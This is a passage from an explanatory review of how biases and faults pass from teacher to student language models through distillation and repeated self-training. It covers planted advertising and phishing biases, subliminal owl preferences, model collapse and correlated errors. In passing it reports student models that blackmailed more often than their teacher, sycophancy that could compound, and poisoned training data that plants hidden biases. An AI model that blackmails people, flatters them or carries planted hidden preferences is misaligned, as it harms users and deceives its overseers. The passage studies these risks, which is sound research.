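The paper's abstract highlights the student's 76.9% rate on the targeted task, but the teacher already reached 69.4%, so the student's rate was only about 1.11 times the teacher's. The rates also varied between runs by 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student, so this result alone could be chance. Chaudhari and colleagues also planted five other biases, including phishing links, unrequested meat dishes in recipe summaries and insecure habits in computer code. In all nine comparisons on a single targeted task, the student's rate was higher than the teacher's, by a factor of 1.03 to 1.55. Because the direction was the same every time, the amplification is probably real, but it is usually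 modest.

On unfamiliar tasks, the increase was much larger. The paper's headline figure, a 29-fold increase, comes from the third row, where the rate rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. Since each rate comes from 500 test answers, the teacher advertised in only about eight of them, and another eight would have halved the ratio. The difference in percentage points is a steadier measure, and it ranges from 28 to 45 across the four pairs. By either measure, the student often advertised on tasks where its teacher almost never did. This happened between model families as well as within them, so it didn't depend on shared weights. The advertisements were also visible in the training answers, so this was ordinary rather than subliminal learning.

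The paper includes no test of why the students exceeded their teachers. Narrow training would explain the results on unfamiliar tasks well. In the untargeted version, 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained advertising. If the teacher advertised as often in the student's 5,000 training answers as it did in the test, about 69% of those answers contained advertising. In the targeted version, the training answers for nine of the student's ten tasks contained no advertising, and the student in the main experiment never advertised outside the targeted task, even when summarising film reviews. But the poisoned examples also differed between the two versions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clean answers.

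The student's earlier training also mattered. A student that started from a version of Gemma that was only pretrained advertised in 50.6% of answers on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 36.6% for one that started as an assistant. This fits the evidence from Gemini and Conmy's experiments that models with little assistant training pick up more of a teacher's manner.

Decoding may explain part of the smaller gain on the targeted task. If a student can't distinguish the reviews its teacher would follow with an advertisement, it may learn that one is slightly more likely than not after every review. Greedy decoding, which the main results used, would then produce one nearly every time. When Chaudhari and colleagues repeated a targeted test with other methods, the student led the teacher by 12.0 points with beam search, which looks for the most likely whole answer, 10.2 with greedy decoding, and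 8.0 and 4.6 with two forms of sampling. This order is consistent with decoding contributing, but with 500 answers per rate, chance could easily move each difference by several points. The student still led under sampling, so decoding is unlikely to be the whole cause.

### When the child's own weakness looks inherited

The child in distillation is usually smaller than its parent, and a small model can be more biased for reasons unrelated to its teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of size by training the same small network with and without a teacher.

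They first looked at image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, they divided the accuracy by the model's overall accuracy and compared the results over five training runs. The paper's best-known finding is that distillation significantly affected up to 41% of classes, based on 408 classes in which a student trained with a teacher differed from the same network trained without one. For another pair of networks, the number was 426. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so most of these differences are probably real. But accuracy rose in some classes and fell in others, so the 41% doesn't measure how much distillation amplified a fault.

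The number of affected classes depended on the distillation temperature. This is calculated in the same way as sampling temperature, but it is set above 1 to make the probabilities that the student has to match more even. If a teacher gives a picture a 99% probability of showing a cat and a 1% probability of showing a dog, a temperature of 10 changes these to 61% and 39%. The student can then learn much more from the small probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers. As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the number of classes in which the student differed significantly from its teacher fell from 314 to 86, while the number in which it differed significantly from the network trained without a teacher rose from 77 to 408. A higher temperature therefore made the student more like its teacher, whether the teacher was good or bad at a particular class.

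Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measured fairness with the equalised odds difference. A classifier that detects smiles, for instance, can miss a larger share of smiles in one group of people than in another, or more often report smiles that aren't there. The equalised odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, and zero is best.

| Test and groups compared | Teacher | Small model without a teacher | Student at temperature 1 | Student at a high temperature |
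|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles in photographs, by age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 4.98 (at 10) |
| Toxic posts, by whether they concern gender | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 (at 9) |
| Toxic posts, by whether they concern race | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 (at 9) |

The small model was slightly less fair when trained without a teacher than when distilled at temperature 1, so distillation had not made the unfairness worse. Comparing the student only with its teacher would suggest that it had, since the student's unfairness was greater, in the last row by more than five times. Here the teachers were fairer than the small models, so imitating them more closely helped. If the teacher had been the less fair of the two, a high temperature might have made the student less fair. The improvement also stopped at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities became almost equal and the student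 could learn very little from them.

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) studied models that rely on misleading cues. For example, a model deciding whether one sentence follows from another might simply check whether they share many words. The researchers compared each model's score on ordinary test examples with its score on examples where such cues fail. The gap was generally wider for smaller students than for their teachers, and a larger teacher didn't reliably narrow it. With the smallest student, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a bigger one widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student may lack the capacity to learn what a much larger teacher does.

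Compared with training the same students without teachers, distillation improved their results on ordinary examples but hardly changed them on examples where the cues fail. The gap between the two widened mostly because the students got better at the ordinary examples, so it is weak evidence that the teacher made them worse at the others. The gap is still a risk for a firm that tests only on ordinary examples, because the student will look more reliable than it is.

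### Does matching the training data prevent amplification?

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) gave a general argument that amplification should be small when a model's outputs keep the proportions of its training data. They studied models whose output ends up on the internet, where developers collect it to train later models. In one example, two thirds of the female healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses, while a model that samples its labels will call about two thirds of them nurses, so the next model will learn from data with the original proportions.

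They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output stays within some small amount δ of the bias in its training data. If each round of training adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, they proved that the total amplification is at most

(m + k)/m · δ

With four model-labelled examples for every human one, the limit is 5δ, so an error of 1 percentage point could grow to at most 5 points, however many rounds follow. If people add no new examples, m is zero and the formula gives no limit. This would apply to a system of models that make other models without people, although what then happens over repeated steps is a separate question.

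Their experiments mostly support the argument. From a collection of photographs, they chose activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. A model trained on the collection predicted "female" for 90% of these pictures, so a single step added about 20 points. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The first model wrote an average of 2.5 quotation marks per passage with beam search and 0.4 with a form of sampling.

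Choosing the most likely label isn't always harmful, however. When half of the training pictures showed dogs, an image classifier predicted dogs only slightly too often, even after many rounds of retraining. Networks that fit their training examples very closely can reproduce the original proportions without sampling, probably because they give an ambiguous picture the label of the training pictures it most resembles. Even with sampling, a model can show a fault less often than its training data. The text used to train GPT-2 was toxic in 23% of cases, but the model's output was toxic in only 14.5%.

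The argument covers the step from the training data to the child, but not the earlier step from the parent to the data. In the best-of-four example, the parent has a fault in 10% of its answers and the selected data has it in 34%. A perfectly calibrated child would match the data and so show the fault more than three times as often as its parent. The developer would have to compare the data with the parent's unselected answers to see where the increase came from.

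The guarantee also assumes that the student is tested on the same kinds of prompt it trained on. Chaudhari and colleagues' results fit this limitation well. Their students exceeded their teachers by 2 to 26 points on the kinds of task they had trained on. The increases of 28 to 45 points came on tasks outside the training data, to which the argument doesn't apply. The Gemini students that blackmailed more than their teacher were also in a situation unlike their general training prompts. An assistant trained on purchasing might therefore look no worse than its parent in purchasing tests but promote Acme far more often than its parent when someone asks it to plan a trip.

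All of these experiments cover a single step or a simple loop, and people chose the models, data and tests. An automated system would probably combine several causes of amplification, and their effects wouldn't simply add up. Suppose again that a parent picks Acme over one equally good rival in 10% of its answers, and that a biased grader keeps one answer from every four. Acme is then the choice in 34% of the child's training examples. If the child learns this rate exactly and then uses greedy decoding, it will never pick Acme. If the grader chooses from eight instead, Acme is the choice in 57%, and the child will pick it every time.

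## Do inherited faults grow or fade over many generations?

Small changes from parent to child can add up over a long lineage, in either direction. A simple recursion gives a first idea of which way a fault will go. Suppose each child shows the fault with gain g, and a share a of its training data comes from a clean outside source, such as human experts. If the clean data dilutes the fault in proportion, then

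child's excess = (1 − a) · g · parent's excess

where the excess is the rate of the fault above that of a clean control. Take a gain of 1.2. With 10% clean data, each generation multiplies the excess by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and the fault doubles in about nine generations. With 20% clean data, the factor is 0.96, and the fault halves in about seventeen. The dividing line is a = 1 − 1/g, which here is one sixth. These figures are an illustration, not measurements.

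The recursion works only when faults are small and conditions are steady. A rate can't exceed 100%, so growth must eventually slow. The gain can also change between generations. The owl lineages of Vo and colleagues lost far more of the preference at the first step, on average, than at any later step. Clean data may also dilute some faults more than others, as it did with date confusion and blackmail in the Gemini experiments.

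Training can also add new errors at every step. If each generation passes on 96% of the fault it inherited and adds half a percentage point of its own, the fault settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.96), or 12.5 points, rather than fading to zero.

### Why rare cases disappear first

The recursion includes only the average size of a fault, but chance also matters because every child learns from a limited sample of its parent's output. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described one consequence, model collapse, in *Nature*. When developers repeatedly train models on model-written data, the output drifts away from the original data and loses the rare cases found there.

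Fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) over and over again has the same effect. Suppose a supplier's real delivery times average 20 days, with a standard deviation of 5. A very simple model records the mean and variance of 100 real deliveries and then writes 100 new delivery times with the same mean and variance. The next model fits its own curve to those 100, and so on. Each model calculates the variance from its sample's own mean, which is closer to the sampled points than the true mean is. The variance therefore comes out slightly too small on average:

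expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ · original variance

where n is the number of examples in each generation. With 100 examples, the expected variance falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. A standard correction (dividing by n − 1 instead of n) keeps the average constant, but a typical lineage still narrows. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99%, and such small losses accumulate.

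The narrowing affects rare cases far more than common ones. Originally, about 16% of deliveries took longer than 25 days, and about one in 740 took longer than 35. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays at 20, about 5% take longer than 25 days, but only about one in 2.8 million takes longer than 35. An assistant trained on the last batch would have almost no reason to plan for a very late delivery.

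Rare choices can also disappear. If one purchase in 1,000 goes to a specialist supplier, a random sample of 1,000 purchases has a 37% chance of including none from that supplier. A child that reproduces the frequencies in its data will then never choose that supplier, and neither will its descendants.

A fault can itself be a rare case, so collapse sometimes removes one. Suppose a fault appears in 10% of answers and nothing favours or discourages it. Its share changes at random from one generation to the next until it reaches 0% or 100%. It disappears in nine lineages out of ten and takes over in the rest. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the average time to either outcome as about 6,500 generations if each child learns from 10,000 answers, but only about 20 if each learns from 30. Chance alone is therefore a minor concern when the fault is common and the data set is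 large.

### What keeping the original data changes

In the delivery example, each batch replaced the one before. If the developers instead keep the real deliveries and every later batch, and fit each new model to the whole collection, the newest batch supplies 1/t of the data at generation t. The squared error it adds to the mean is therefore only 1/t² of that from a single fit. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total expected squared error stays below 1.65 times that of a single fit. With replacement, it is nearly ten times that of a single fit after ten generations. Keeping all the data also limits the average loss of variance to less than 2%, however many generations follow.

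*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) also found that accumulating data can prevent collapse, whereas replacing it hastens collapse. Later studies suggest that the outcome depends on how developers generate the data and how much human data they keep, according to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026).

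Keeping old data is less effective against a systematic fault that the data already contains. With a gain of 1.2 and no clean data, such a fault doubles in about four generations if each batch replaces the last. If every batch is kept, the fault still grows, but takes about fifty generations to double. Keeping every batch also makes a fault with a gain below 1 fade more slowly, because the old faulty text, such as purchasing conversations in which a firm's models favoured Acme, stays in the collection.

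### Drift towards the learner's own habits

A child's own tendencies also affect what it learns. Researchers study this through iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the one before and teaches the next. Chazelle and Wang (2016) mention in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett was using such chains in 1932 to expose people's hidden biases.

Suppose a learner can have one of two habits. With the Acme habit it buys from Acme 80% of the time, and with the fair habit 30% of the time. Before it sees any examples, it considers the Acme habit 20% likely. This starting assumption is its prior. Each child sees a single purchase by its parent, uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each habit is, and adopts one at random with those probabilities. If the parent bought from Acme, the child adopts the Acme habit with probability

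(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.4

Otherwise, the probability is about 0.07. The table shows how likely a descendant is to have the Acme habit.

| Original parent | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme habit | 33% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Fair habit | 17% | 19% | 20% | 20% |

In a chain of Bayesian learners, where each generation teaches the next, the descendants of a faulty parent and of a faultless one both end at the learners' prior, the assumptions they held before being taught. A fault that is stronger in the original parent than in the prior weakens over the generations, and a fault in the prior emerges even if the original parent lacked it. Chazelle and Wang explain that such a chain works like a Gibbs sampler, a standard method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution. After a while, the learners are taught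 nothing they don't already know. Teaching more in each generation slows the drift towards the prior, and a slight, steady increase in the amount taught can stop it.

According to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), which cites Griffiths and Kalish (2007), the information passed along such a chain of learners eventually mirrors the learners' minds. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) ran 300 generations of ten small neural networks. The networks learned monotone quantifiers (words such as "most") more easily than other quantifiers. For example, "at least three" is monotone because if it is true of some number of things, it is also true of any larger number. The chains started from random meanings and developed monotone quantifiers, although the bias in each network was slight.

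A language model's base model and architecture make some behaviours easier to learn than others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats these tendencies as the prior when a model trains on its own output, although the model has no explicit prior. Its experiments use 50,000 passages per generation, more than typical experiments with people, and this larger number slows the amplification of biases but doesn't eliminate it.

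*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) summarises a more general result from Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved that biases in a model's prior must grow under repeated training of this kind and observed growth in an experiment on answer length. The proof applies to their Bayesian framework and to biases the learners already have, so it doesn't imply that a planted preference for owls would grow in a model that otherwise never mentions them.

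### Repeated distillation as a physics problem

*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares repeatedly distilling a model into a smaller one with renormalisation, a method from physics for calculating how a system behaves as its fine details are repeatedly averaged away. In the paper's theory, the fault is the loss of a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones.

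Let R be the probability that a model answers an ordinary request, and S the probability that it refuses a harmful one. The ability to tell them apart is

K = ln[R/(1 − R)] + ln[S/(1 − S)]

A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of ordinary ones has a K of about 4.4. If K is 0, the model refuses harmful requests no more often than ordinary ones.

Two things change K in each generation. The student is smaller than its teacher, so before distillation it has lost a fraction λ of the teacher's K. Distillation then restores some of it, depending on how strongly training pulls the student towards the teacher, which the theory describes by a number γ. If students start with no general tendency to answer or refuse, the equation simplifies to

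change in K per generation = −λK + 4γ · tanh(K/4)

For small K, the last term is about γK, so the ability disappears over the generations if λ is greater than γ. If λ is smaller, K settles at a stable level, because tanh never exceeds 1 while the loss keeps growing with K. For example, with λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, K settles at about 7.7, and the model gets both kinds of request right 98% of the time. When students start with a strong tendency to answer or refuse everything, the ability may survive only if the original teacher's K was above some threshold.

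The theory predicts that repeated distillation won't improve or damage this ability without limit, and that making each student too small can destroy it. But it relies on the strong assumptions that there are only two kinds of request and two kinds of response, that every generation shrinks by the same proportion, and that training pulls each student only weakly towards its teacher. The paper's comparison with data also tests only the formula for K. When other researchers varied how readily one fixed model refused requests, K stayed close to 3.5. This supports the trade-off between R and S in a single model but isn't evidence of what happens over several generations.

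### Ten generations of owl lovers

Vo's owl lineages, by contrast, were measured over ten generations. The researchers made each parent by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 question-and-answer pairs that praised owls. The parent then continued 30,000 number sequences, and a filter kept only answers made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation. They asked every model 20 questions that invited it to choose an animal, repeated each question three times, and counted the answers that mentioned owls.

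Mentions fell from 100% of answers in the parents to 55.6% in their first children and 21.1% at generation ten, when the three lineages stood at 20%, 18% and 25%. From generation one to generation ten, the average fraction kept at each step was

(21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

so the preference lost about 10% of its remaining strength per generation. At that rate it would halve roughly every six and a half generations.

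The loss also seemed to slow, from an average of 14% per step in the first half of the chain to 7% in the second. The big drop at the beginning may be a special case, because the parents learned from text about owls and every later model learned from numbers. A possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the first child picks up mainly the part of the preference that numbers can carry, which would then be easier to pass on again.

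It is also unclear whether the preference would eventually disappear. If it kept losing 10% per generation, it would fall to about 2% by generation thirty. But a curve that levels off at around 23% fits the ten measurements slightly better than one that falls to zero. Vo and colleagues say ten generations are too few to decide between the two curves.

The researchers also looked for the preference inside the models. Training on owl text had shifted each parent's activations in one direction, so they measured how far each descendant's activations had shifted the same way. To keep the test independent, they calculated the direction from the other two lineages' parents. Near the end of the network, the first children had 71% to 80% of their parents' shift, and generation ten still had 57.5%. The internal shift therefore faded more slowly than the behaviour.

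The difference was even greater when the researchers left out Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training. Generation ten then mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, although the internal shift was still detectable on every question. The original parents mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers without the prompt, so the questions could still bring out the preference. When the prompt instead said the model was ChatGPT, generation ten mentioned owls in 3 of 180 answers.

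To check that the trace could still affect behaviour, Vo and colleagues took the difference in activations between a generation-ten model and the original Qwen, then added it at high strength to the original Qwen's activations as it wrote. This made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of answers without any system prompt. A developer who looked for owl mentions in the generation-ten model's own answers, also without a system prompt, would have concluded that the preference was gone.

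In a fourth lineage, the preference for owls died out. The parent preferred owls as strongly as the others did but mostly answered the number task in words, so only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter. The researchers then trained children on just 444 examples from one of the successful parents. These children mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers to another set of questions, compared with 36.7% for a child trained on all of that parent's usable examples and 2.5% for the untrained model. The preference therefore probably died out at least partly because there was too little data.

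Across eight parent models that differed only in their random seed, the share of usable answers ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The researchers picked two of their three main lineages for a high share, so the 10% loss per generation describes lineages that were likely to succeed. The average over randomly chosen parents could be quite different.

### Traits that the training text displays

Roe and colleagues let traits show in the text itself, which should make them easier to inherit than the owl preference, which had to pass through numbers. They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, a belief in luck, contempt for humanity and a mystical enthusiasm they called "bliss". Each model then answered everyday requests for advice, and they trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the answers to produce the next generation. Another model rated each trait from 1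 to 100. A lineage counted as amplifying if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss trait stayed steady, and in some settings it lasted for at least 20 generations without growing. When the models wrote documents instead of chat answers, traits grew stronger in only 12 of 270 lineages.

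Growth was also sensitive to small changes. The belief in luck grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40, but it almost vanished within six generations when the first model learned it from 26. Several cases of growth disappeared when the researchers used more data per generation, as one would expect if chance was partly responsible. The models that showed the most growth often stopped making sense, and one ended up answering almost entirely with lucky emojis.

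Roe and colleagues repeated the lineages that had amplified, with new random choices, to see whether they would amplify again. Of 170 repeats that kept the same first model, 43 amplified, compared with only 1 of 170 when the first model was also retrained. The second figure understates how common amplification is, because for some traits the retrained model often failed to acquire the trait, which left nothing to amplify.

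Roe and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found instead that political bias grew when they repeatedly trained GPT-2 on political documents it had written. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and a slant has more chances to show in political articles than in everyday advice. Roe's experiments used newer models with up to 70 billion weights, but they covered only 12 test questions per trait and relied on another model's ratings. Neither result can be assumed to hold for all biases in all models.

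### Restarting from the base or continuing from the last child

In Vo's lineages and most of Roe's, every generation started from the same original weights, so faults could pass to the next generation only through the training data. If a developer instead continues training the latest child, faults can also pass through the weights.

Roe and colleagues compared the two approaches using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version better. When each generation continued from the last, bliss and the belief in luck grew strongly, and contempt for humanity grew moderately. When each generation restarted from the original model,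 the growth mostly disappeared. A trait grew in only one restarted setting, and it stopped growing after the second generation.

A trait can grow over generations if each generation starts from the rate the last one reached, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of answers, and one round of preference training adds 1 to its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which raises the rate to 23%. If the next generation restarts at 10% and gets the same training, it also reaches 23%. If it continues from 23%, it reaches 45%, and after five rounds in total the rate is 94%.

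Continuing from the last child isn't enough to cause growth by itself. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting, they found no amplification. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. For each text x that a model writes, let ∇ log p(x) be the change in weights that would make x more likely. Averaged over everything the model might write, these changes cancel out:

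Σ p(x) · ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

A model trained on its own writing changes only by chance, provided that the developer samples from its exact probabilities and trains on everything it writes. Training pushes up the probability of each text in proportion to how often the model already writes it, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel out on average. Preference pairs, filters and lower sampling temperatures break this balance.

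Proskurina and colleagues did find growth when each round started from the previous round's model. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the latest model then wrote new biographies, and the researchers trained it further on those alone. In one version, the model completed the beginnings of real biographies; in the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gender gap in the table summarises how differently the model recognised the professions of men and women, and higher numbers mean more inequality. The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%.

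| Round | Gender gap, completed biographies | Knowledge score | Gender gap, whole biographies | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias gets worse before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while the knowledge score hardly fell. The later rounds are less clear, because when the model wrote whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting level while the knowledge score fell to what guessing would achieve. A model that can no longer do the task well has less opportunity to be unfair in it. They also cite improving perplexity, a measure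 of how well a model predicts text, but they measured it on each round's own training data, which may have become easier to predict.

The sampling temperature may explain some of the growth. The researchers used 0.9, which makes likely outputs slightly more likely. If a model gives Acme a 60% probability against one rival and each generation learns the resulting proportions exactly, Acme's probability rises to 67% after five generations and 97% after twenty. Restarting every generation from the base model wouldn't prevent this, because the growth acts through the training data. Proskurina and colleagues also report worsening bias in their restarted version.

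Restarting from the base model also can't remove the base's own faults, since each restart brings them back. If the base favours Acme, a firm can correct that preference in one child and still find it in the next. But if a fault first appeared in a child, a later model trained from the base may not have it.

All these lineages repeated the same task in every generation. In a system that made specialists automatically, a purchasing model might train a travel model, which might train a legal one. A preference for Acme would rarely appear in travel or legal text, so it might fade from the training data. But if each specialist continued from the previous one's weights, the preference could remain in the weights unnoticed until a later model bought supplies again.

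### Selecting the favourites in every generation

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They choose the answers they consider best, and users choose again among these by sharing or approving some. Falahati and colleagues studied what happens if this selection is repeated indefinitely. In their theory, the probability of keeping an answer increases with eʳ, where r is its score.

If faulty answers always score 0.2 higher than clean ones and the grader chooses from a large pool, each generation multiplies the odds of the fault by e^0.2, or about 1.22. A fault in 1% of answers would then reach 50% in about 23 generations. Growth looks exponential at first and slows as the fault becomes common, which corrects one weakness of the simple recursion.

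When the owner and the public both select answers, the result depends on whether they share any favourites. If they do, only the shared favourites survive, so a fault that appeals to both, such as flattery, could take over. If they don't, the owner's preferences decide what survives and the public can only choose among those answers, because the owner selects first in each round.

The theory assumes that preferences never change, that each model learns its selected data perfectly, and that model-written data eventually far outweighs the original data. It therefore doesn't account for the protection that a steady supply of clean data would give. Falahati and colleagues also tested the theory with GPT-2, using the length of replies as the trait. When both groups preferred replies of four words, the average length settled at four within ten rounds. The paper's text and figure give different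 word ranges for the tests in which the groups disagreed, so those results are harder to interpret. Length is also much easier to select for than a subtle bias.

### Do biases compound with each generation?

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in their commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, that biases become more entrenched with each new model. They cite studies in which many biases persisted or got worse in later models, and hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences. They argue that the resulting decisions then enter the data used to train the next model.

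Each part of the loop is plausible, but the commentary doesn't measure the whole loop. Comparing successive commercial models can't show that one inherited its bias from another, because developers also change the size, data and training methods. According to the commentary, hidden biases grow as models get larger, so size alone could explain a worsening trend. The loop also requires people's decisions to make up enough of the next model's training data to affect it, which the hiring experiments don't test.

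The controlled lineages contradict the claim as a general rule. The owl preference faded, and most of Roe's traits faded or held steady. Traits grew most reliably when training pushed in the same direction in every generation and each child continued from the last. Commercial training includes such pressures, for example the reward that apparently favoured OpenAI's goblins. Sycophancy could therefore realistically compound, because users and graders often like it. A slight preference for Acme that nobody rewards is less likely to compound, unless the base model already has it or the sampling method favours it.

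Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to keep old models available and to give researchers access to versions from successive stages of training. With that access, researchers could measure the same bias after each stage and find out where it grew.

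## What changes when one parent has thousands of children?

A fault can become more dangerous without growing between generations. Suppose a parent passes on its faults with a gain of 1, so that each child is as faulty as its parent. If thousands of firms use children of that parent, their models may all go wrong in the same way at the same time.

### Why shared faults are riskier

Imagine 1,000 firms that each run a purchasing assistant with a 1% chance of a serious fault, such as paying some invoices twice. On average, ten assistants will have the fault. If the faults arise independently, the number will usually be close to ten, and it will exceed 20 less than once in 500 times. But if the fault can only come from a common parent model and every child inherits it, there is a 99% chance that no assistant has it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still ten, but an insurer that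 could easily pay ten claims might go bankrupt if all 1,000 firms claimed at once.

Real siblings probably share some faults and not others. If ρ is the correlation between the faults of any two children, the standard deviation of the number of faulty children is

√(n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where n is the number of children and p is each one's chance of having the fault. In this example it is 3.1 if ρ is 0 and 99.5 if ρ is 1. It already reaches 31.6 when ρ is only 0.1, so with this many children even a weak correlation makes the outcome much less predictable.

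Shared faults also weaken a common safeguard, which is to ask several models and take the majority answer. Suppose three children each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same question:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If the three models share all their errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third models are a waste of money. Suppose instead that the parent's faults make all three wrong on 5% of questions, and their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more children of the same parent to the vote brings this closer to 5% but never below it.

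### How big are real model families?

The Granite family described earlier has 147 models, which is small for Hugging Face. Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models there and found 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tuned child, and about 120 million pairs of siblings. On average, each fine-tuned child has about 1,250 siblings, though a few huge families account for most of that average. The model with the most children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs.

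Some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep, but long ones are rare. There are only 40,922 grandparent-grandchild pairs and 10,965 four-generation chains. A fault in a popular base model is therefore much more likely to reach many children directly than to pass down through many generations.

Laufer and colleagues also tracked how models' stated traits change. About 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, often a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may forbid that. About 23% have a different main task. Children tend to list only a few languages, most often English, even though their parents often list many. A child's model card, the public description of what a model does and how well it works, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards marked as automatically generated. A warning about a fault in the parent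 could easily be missing from the child's card.

Sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent because their traits mostly change in the same direction. For example, if a parent lists ten languages and two developers each make an English-only version, the children's language lists match exactly, but each includes only one of the parent's ten languages. If traits changed at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because two sets of changes would separate them instead of one.

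These similarities come from model cards and from labels such as licence and language, so they don't show that siblings behave alike. But they do suggest that if many developers fine-tune the same base on the same popular data set, all their models may learn a fault from the data that the parent never had.

### Which base models dominate?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of them. Among models created in the last year of the study, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. The largest share, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, an account that mainly republishes other developers' models in compressed form, so its downloads don't show which base models people were using.

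To deal with this problem, Longpre and colleagues also credited each download to the developer of the underlying base model. By that measure, developers outside the top 20 increased their share from 20% to more than half. This fits poorly with Câmara's claim, made without a count, that most models in use outside the United States and China descend from a few families. But the download figures include image and speech models, and one download may lead to a single experiment or a product with a million users. Neither source establishes what share of the language models in use descend from a few families, and the download figures are more than a year old.

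### Do different models make the same mistakes?

When a question has several wrong answers, a majority vote can fail only if enough models choose the same wrong one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models do this. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 349 models on Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, and 71 on Stanford's Helm, where every question had four. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with 12.7% and 33.3% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

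They then used regression to estimate how much a shared company, a shared architecture (the design of the network) and accuracy each contributed. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which two models chose the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers picked at random | 12.7 | 33.3 |
| Two models of average accuracy from different companies | 39.8 | 60.2 |
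| Added if the company is the same | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Added if the architecture is the same | 7.6 | not tested |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.6 |

For Hugging Face, the second row covers pairs of models that also have different architectures. These pairs had no obvious connection, yet they agreed 27 points more often than chance would predict. Sharing an architecture added less than 8 points.

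However, random guessing is a very low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting and people who had never met would also tend to choose them. Errors in the answer key also raise the measured agreement, because accurate models will give the same right answer and all be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Comparing the models' mistakes with people's would help to show how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

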